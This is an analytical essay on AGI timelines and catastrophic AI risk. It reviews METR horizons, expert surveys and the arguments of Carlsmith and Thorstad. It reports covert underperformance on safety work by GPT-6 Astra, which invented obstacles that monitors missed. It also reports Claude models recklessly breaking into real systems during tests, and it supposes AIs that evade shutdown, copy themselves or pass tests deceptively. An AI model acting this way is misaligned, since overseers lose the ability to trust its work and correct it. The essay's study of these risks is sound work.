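If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, in about 22 months. That is a 74-fold increase, or a little over six doublings. The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
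| The true horizon now is 2.3 times shorter | Early 2029 |
| AI must succeed 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon is now a tenth as long | Autumn 2029 |
| Doubling slows to every seven months | Mid-2030 |

The most important assumption is that the current pace of doubling continues. A return to the seven-month doubling that METR first reported would delay the date by almost two years, while even a large error in the estimate of today's horizon would move it by only a few months.

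*METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put the median time to AGI at three years if the length of tasks AI can complete kept growing on its current trend, but expected that growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and they can't keep doing that once it takes up much of their computing budget. By November there was no sign of the slowdown. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes why growth might instead speed up. An AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a job of several weeks may need little more to manage one of several months, in which case growth would become faster than exponential.

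Recent progress doesn't settle which trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of ability, but it found no acceleration on a fourth.

The extrapolation also assumes that a 2,000-hour horizon is meaningful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 1,000 hours to 2,000. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a practical reason to doubt that these steps are alike. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. If AI agents could divide up the work and keep good enough records,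 an 80-hour horizon might be enough for projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to extend the trend by even a year. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. A few weeks later, after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, she decided her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours in late November is much closer to her first forecast, though the new tasks make the comparison rough.

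The last assumption is that a software test can detect AGI. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across types of work.

### From test tasks to paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary employment by testing AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

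This is strong evidence that recent progress extends beyond tests that a computer can mark. It is harder to use it to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Although the score rose more than sixteenfold, two more doublings would take it past 100%, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. Even a score of 100% would only cover work that starts with a written brief and ends with a finished product.

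Other tests of real work give less impressive results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

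A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated this horizon for models from their scores on a general index of ability, then compared the estimates with the horizons shown in OpenAI's and Google's published records of how their staff use AI. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Critics have objected that the index may be the wrong one to use, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

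If real work stays 33 times harder, the delay is only about 18 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at the current pace. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because the horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, METR's doubling time is too short for forecasting when AI could do a researcher's job, and the dates in the table are too early by an unknown amount.

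### What the expert panel expects

In the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters gave forecasts for AGI in the demanding sense described earlier, a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

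The three dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall probabilities.

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. It would be a mistake to report that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050.

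These figures are rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI arriving this century at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of it arriving by 2039, if it arrives this century, at 30%, 10% and 25%. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 25%, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 15%, 8% and about 24%, and the median of those is 15%.

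The panel also forecast how high the longest 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, would be by the end of 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and while it was still running, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The rise that the median expert had expected to take about eight months was already nearly complete.

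The experts were also cautious about the next step, giving an even chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the Mythos figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in October 2026. Experts who underestimate progress on software may also have put AGI too late, but the AGI question covers lawyers, managers and therapists too, and an error about coding is weak evidence about those jobs.

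Forecasts in older surveys also changed quickly. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. A year earlier they had been 2060 and 2164. These shifts of 13 and 48 years are still smaller than the 69-year gap between the two wordings in the 2023 survey.

### Forecasts from Google DeepMind

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner than the panel. *The Free Press Journal* reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer." On 25 November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg has used "Minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking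 people can typically do.

| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | An agent with typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | By late 2028 or late 2029 |
| Expert panel | A commercial system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within the cost limit | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |

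Legg and the panel may disagree less than their dates suggest, because Legg's agent would have fewer requirements to meet. It would not have to do work that a typical person could not do, such as that of a good surgeon's adviser, tax lawyer or physicist. It also would not have to be on sale, affordable or recognised as AGI by a majority of a panel.

Hassabis's date is much harder to explain in this way. As a test of AGI, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any professional at the 90th percentile could do that. Hassabis seems to expect a system that is, in some respects, at least as hard to build as the panel's AGI, and to expect it decades sooner, so at least one of them is probably badly wrong about the pace of progress. He and Legg can see unreleased models, which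 is a good reason to take them seriously, but their company also benefits when people believe AGI is near.

### Will slow institutions delay the effects?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, even if AI finds new drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

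This argument is about AI's effects, so it isn't evidence that AGI will arrive late. A laboratory could build a system that met every definition above while most hospitals and courts went on much as before. The experts on the panel even seem to think that very large effects could come before AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2039 was only about 20%.

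The main reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI research may be an exception to slow adoption. An AI company can give its own researchers a new model the day it is ready, because it doesn't have to protect patients or convince a regulator first. If AI then does the research that produces better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, capabilities could advance quickly while the rest of society adapts slowly.

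There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR examined internal data at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

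Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the speed-up. Doubling the pace of research is also much less than replacing researchers. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

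Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The key question is therefore how much of AI research consists of work like coding and optimisation, where models now match or beat most of the skilled people METR has tested, and how much depends on choosing what to work on. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether automation would make progress accelerate or level off. It adds that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how research works.

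### What a date leaves open

Even a reliable date for AGI would not show whether the system would be safe, so the panel's ninth wave covered catastrophe separately. A time horizon is based on whether an AI finished its tasks, so two models with the same 27-hour horizon could differ in whether they would stop when told to. METR does look for attempts in which a model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, but it does so to correct the score.

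Evidence that AI is speeding up research is just as hard to interpret. AI tools might help safety researchers as much as everyone else, or they might leave safety researchers less time before the next, more capable system. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that the existing data, mostly test scores, may not show which is happening, or whether people can still oversee the research as it gets faster.

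## Evidence on whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so researchers can't calculate the conditional risk *r* from past cases. They have to estimate it by reasoning about how such a system would behave and by observing today's weaker systems. Surveys of experts add less evidence than one might expect from the number of people surveyed, because many of them have never studied the question closely.

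### From misaligned goals to a permanent loss of control

The argument behind most of the concern has five steps, all of which must happen for this kind of catastrophe to occur: people build capable agents, the agents' goals differ from people's, the agents seek power, human defences fail, and the loss is permanent.

*Capable agents.* Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) focuses on systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Companies have strong reasons to build them because an AI that can plan is useful for many jobs. This step in the argument would fail if collections of narrow tools could do the same work just as well.

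*Different goals.* Developers can't write down everything people care about, so they reward behaviour they can measure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program that was rewarded for leaving few dry tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. The first program exploited a badly chosen reward, while the second learned a goal that matched the right one only in its training environment. Similar failures in much more capable systems would support this step. It would lose support if researchers learned to read an AI's goals directly and consistently found the intended ones, even in situations unlike its training.

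*Power-seeking.* Money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might all pursue them. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. The best evidence for it would be capable systems that resist shutdown or gather resources without being asked, in settings they believe to be real. Evidence that such systems repeatedly pass up safe opportunities to gain power would count against it.

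*Failed defences.* People may notice a power-seeking AI and stop it. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that catches its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. An AI that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers is much harder to stop. An AI that can predict what its overseers look for may also behave well until misbehaving would serve its goals. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence of safety, unless testers can show that their tests would catch such an AI.

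An AI able to take control from humanity would probably be able to keep it. Carlsmith counts the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. A reader who expects AI to create a good future without human control could disagree. No experiment would settle that disagreement, because it is partly about values.

### Misuse

Misuse is a separate route to catastrophe, because the AI does what its user wants. Swoboda and colleagues are most concerned about biological and chemical weapons. Language models can pass expert knowledge of deadly pathogens to people who lack it, and the cost of making DNA to order is falling quickly. Small groups might then be able to do what only experts could before.

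The case that misuse of AI could cause a catastrophe would be stronger if novices with AI help completed laboratory work that unaided novices could not. It would be weaker if a lack of hands-on skill still stopped them, or if DNA suppliers reliably refused dangerous orders. Solving alignment would not be enough to prevent misuse, since an AI that follows instructions perfectly would also follow instructions from someone who wants to kill people, unless its developers had taught it to refuse.

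AI misuse is a more plausible cause of mass death than of extinction, because killing everyone is much harder than killing millions. Some people who dismiss the danger of runaway superintelligence accept that AI could contribute to mass death. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but think flawed AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example if a government let it launch nuclear weapons.

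### Carlsmith's estimate, with and without the date

Carlsmith split the misalignment argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
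| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In the original report, from April 2021, he rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

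The 65% in the first row is a forecast about timing. Dividing the total by it (5.1% ÷ 65%) gives a conditional risk of 7.9%, which is the risk for someone who is sure that such systems will be possible by 2070 but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith. The revised conditional risk must be above 10%, because the timing premise can't be more than 100% likely, and it is above 15% if that premise stayed at 65%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates timing from risk by listing timelines as a precondition of the argument.

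Even the 7.9% depends somewhat on dates. If the systems arrived in 2069, they would have only a year to cause a catastrophe before the forecast ended, and Carlsmith says a later end date would raise his numbers. The figure also leaves out misuse. Carlsmith would raise his 5% by a percentage point or two to cover power-seeking that doesn't quite fit the premises.

Small changes to the probabilities of the premises change the overall estimate a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four premises between the first and the last doubles the conditional risk to 16%. With the timing premise still at 65%, the total risk becomes 10.4%, so modest changes to these four premises would be enough to explain the revision.

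A long chain of premises may also push estimates down. Carlsmith acknowledges that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. He also acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought it overconfident to be 95% sure of avoiding such a disaster. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises the related concern, shared by the AI researcher Nate Soares, that safety may be the outcome that needs many things to happen, whereas the chain treats catastrophe that way.

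How an estimate divides the problem into steps can reverse the answer. If five conditions each have an 80% chance of being met, the probability of catastrophe is 33% when catastrophe requires all five, but 67% when safety requires all five. Carlsmith replies that an estimate with fewer steps can hide necessary conditions. Neither way of dividing the problem is neutral, so it is worth trying both.

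### Predicting the outcome without the date

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think this outcome is easy to predict, but they don't claim to know when it will happen, which they consider hard to predict. Similarly, a beginner playing a top chess program can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make.

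Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe because of how developers make it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody chooses its goals directly. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy, yet people now make sweeteners with no calories. An AI's goals could be just as loosely connected to what its developers rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares think that very few of the goals it might have would be best served by keeping people alive, and that people would lose any conflict with it.

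The examples show that an outcome can be predictable when the path to it isn't. But people have seen ice melt and chess programs win many times, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. The chess example also assumes that the program is trying to beat its opponent. It supports the claim that human defences would fail, but not the more disputed claim that the AI would have goals that conflict with human survival.

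The prediction has no date, so neither ten more years without a superintelligence nor faster progress on METR's time horizons would show whether it is true. A method that reliably gave AI the goals its developers intended, and kept working as the AI became more capable, would be strong evidence against it.

### Would an AI with the wrong goals seek that much power?

Thorstad thinks the step from goals to power-seeking is much weaker than it looks. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it,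 because he also cares about other people and the law.

Arguments about misalignment have the same gap. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerous. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it was willing to disempower people for it. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some wrong goals, but he sees no good argument that they will be that wrong, and he points out that the tomato and key examples come from very simple systems.

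Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and co-workers defined an agent's power as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

- *s* is the agent's present situation.
- *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in it.
- *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from there with the best possible plan.
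- *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much of a reward's value survives each step of delay.
- The average covers all the rewards the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities.

Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options give more power under most ways of rearranging the rewards. For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places and stay for good in whichever it likes best. Shutdown ranks first in only six of the 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in the other 18.

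Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Second, the result depends on how one counts the options. If nine harmless states, such as counting sheep, replaced the single shutdown state, one of the nine would come first in three-quarters of the rankings, and most agents would stay in a harmless state forever. A sensible agent would treat the nine states as one, but then the original argument from counting fails too. Third, developers don't choose an AI's rewards by shuffling them, just as it isn't luck that a person would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her.

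These objections work well against the theorem but less well against Carlsmith's argument. His argument requires only that some of the systems in use seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for an argument that a wide range of intelligent agents would. A few dangerous systems might be enough to cause a catastrophe, although they would have to overcome whatever safe AI people had on their side.

Thorstad also relies on the good moral understanding of language models. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. This shows that the model could identify the right answer, which would make a crude misreading of instructions less likely. But a premise of the misalignment argument is that an advanced AI will understand what people want, and Carlsmith expects a system with bad goals to give good answers in tests for that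 reason.

Thorstad shows that nobody has established the power-seeking step, not that it is improbable. A reader who accepts his criticisms might lower Carlsmith's 65% estimate for large-scale power-seeking. Lowering it to 20% would reduce the conditional risk from 7.9% to 2.4%.

### Human frailty and the chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular arguments against worrying about superintelligence. According to the argument from human frailty, AI can destroy humanity only if somebody is careless, greedy, gullible or malicious, and there are already good reasons to guard against such failings. On this view, society can reduce the risk with ordinary regulation and good engineering, and needs to spend little on scenarios of AI takeover.

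The argument is right that ordinary precautions help, but people may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Several research groups could each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combined their results. Combining them might be called careless, but if every accident with technology counts as human frailty, the advice to reduce frailty is too general to be useful. The argument also gives no reason to think the danger is small. People have long been careless and greedy, and they might not be able to correct a mistake made with a superintelligence.

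The argument from checkpoints is more optimistic about human control. Richards and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories, and it could kill them on a large scale only if it controlled suitable weapons. Each step towards such a world would give people an opportunity to stop. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.)

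Swoboda and colleagues reply that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are unreliable. It might hack into weapons systems, persuade people to work for it, earn money on financial markets, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off. An AI's dependence on people would also protect them less than it seems to. Needing human workers would give it a reason to prevent extinction but not to leave people in control, just as farmers control the cattle they depend on.

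The better checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. To use that checkpoint, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. New abilities have often surprised AI developers, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

Carlsmith takes a middle position. He expects failures in weaker systems to serve as warnings, and he notes that societies have held back from human cloning and cut their use of nuclear power after accidents. But recognising a problem is easier than solving it, as with greenhouse gas emissions, which are still a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Developers might also respond to a warning by punishing the behaviour they saw, which could teach an AI to avoid detection. How much the checkpoints help depends on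 the time between the first serious warning and the first system that nobody can stop, so here the speed of AI progress affects the danger.

### What AI systems did in 2026

In 2026, two companies reported AI behaviour that bears on these steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

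Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. This is some evidence for the step about goals, since the models gave too much weight to finishing a task and too little to the harm they might do. It is weak evidence for power-seeking, because breaking into computers was the task itself and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The incidents don't show what the models would have done if they had been certain that the systems were real.

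They also show a weakness in the argument from checkpoints, since people can't intervene at a checkpoint if they don't know they have reached it. The barrier between the models and the internet was a kind of checkpoint, and nobody decided to remove it.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

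The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. So the model may have had fairly good values but acted on them badly. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI would seek power, but better evidence that defences can fail, because a model withheld effort and the systems meant to detect this mostly failed to. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so nobody knows whether the gap will be larger in more capable models.

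How much such findings should change an estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on how much more likely they are if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Someone who starts with a conditional risk of 8% and thinks the findings are twice as likely if catastrophe is coming should raise the estimate to about 15%. If immature technology would produce such incidents either way, the estimate shouldn't change. The findings do show that AI has harmful tendencies outside thought experiments, but a reckless hacking test is still very far from the permanent defeat of humanity.

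### What expert estimates are worth

The largest survey on the question is the 2023 one by Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group. In one version, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, three times as high, because a minority gave very high answers. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. "Experts say 5%" is a poor summary of such varied answers. The question also had the same defect as an undated p(doom), since it gave no end date and did not specify whether to assume that advanced AI arrives.

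Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey, to which roughly 20,000 people were invited. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the survey named no mechanism for extinction and, he thought, helped draw attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers share the concern.

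The conditional questions can be useful despite Dietterich's objection, because a person can estimate what would happen if such machines existed without believing that they will. The objection applies to anyone who repeats the answer without the condition. His refusal points to another problem, which is that only about 14% of those invited took part. If sceptics were more likely to decline, the results are too high by an unknown amount. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to defend their numbers.

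A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), gives some idea of the beliefs behind such numbers. The experts' views fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% agreed that self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

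Some 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both and can't be classed as simply worried or unworried. The 42% who agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" were making a judgement about timing and priority more than about danger.

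Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (He writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unconcerned because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may have ignored the arguments because they were unconcerned. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so we can't use the survey to separate these explanations.

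There is direct evidence that hearing the arguments changes people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people who came to hear Soares discuss his book at Harvard. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question assumed that companies would face little outside interference, so the high figures are weak evidence of what other people think. The changes suggest that a newcomer's estimate can depend heavily on which speaker they heard most recently.

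### How much of the disagreement is about dates

People can study AI risk for many hours and still disagree about it. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, reported in full in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

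The two groups disagreed partly about timing. Their estimates for the wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. Many sceptics therefore doubted that AI would lead to disaster soon but were much less sure that it never would.

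Different timelines may not explain the rest of the disagreement. If the sceptics' 30% was mostly for outcomes with low well-being, the two groups would still disagree strongly about extinction. They also disagreed less about when powerful AI would arrive than about how long it would then take to displace humans as the main force in the world. The sceptics had more faith in society's response and doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone.

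The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the groups' views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics cared most about demonstrations of this kind and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group watched for progress in alignment research. The same news will therefore often change only one group's views.

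### Why agreement among language models is weak evidence

In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human answers varied five times as much. In 88% of the models' answers, the most likely cause of a catastrophe was loss of control over AI.

Agreement is good evidence only if those who agree reached their views separately. These models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the published surveys, and developers then trained them to answer in similar ways. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to experts, polls, forecasters or the like. A standard formula shows how little such a crowd may add:

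effective number of opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if all the models make the same mistake. Kauk did not measure *ρ*, but 241 models are worth about two independent opinions if it is 0.5, and fewer than ten even if it is 0.1.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as models repeating the surveys. The more expensive models might assess the danger better, or they might have learned more from what worried people have written. More reasoning time barely changed the estimates, which is a little surprising if the models were working out the answer for themselves. Kauk suggests a better test, which is to exclude published estimates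 from a model's training data and see whether it still gives a similar answer.

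## Harms happening now and how they could add to later catastrophe

Researchers can study the harms of existing AI directly, which nobody can yet do for superintelligence, but the work is still harder than it looks. To establish that an AI system hurt someone, an investigator has to identify an event, link it causally to the system, compare it with what would have happened without the system, and count the people affected.

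A fraud in early 2024 meets most of these conditions. An employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues, then sent about $25 million to criminals. The others on the call were deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people. The event is certain, because the money left the company's accounts. The employee had been suspicious of the original message and paid only after the call, so the causal link is strong, and the message alone would probably have failed. But one case at one company doesn't show how common such frauds are.

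When people count harms from AI, they most often leave out the comparison with what the AI replaced. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that AI sometimes prevents harm by replacing something worse, so a full account has to subtract the harm it prevented. They suggest putting every question about harm in one form: among a stated group of people or systems, exposed in a stated way, how many cases of a stated harm occur in a stated period?

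### Why incident databases do not give rates

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. Two of the main ones are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Their totals look like the missing count, but Mengesha and colleagues explain that such totals mix three things, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = *E* × *h* × *q*

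- *E* is exposure, or how often people use the system or are subject to its decisions.
- *h* is the number of harms per use.
- *q* is the share of harms that somebody reports and the database records.

Suppose that use of a chatbot triples, the harm per use halves, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case. Recorded incidents then triple, although each use has become safer. To work out the harm per use, a researcher needs to know how much the chatbot is used and how likely each case is to be reported, and the incident databases contain neither figure.

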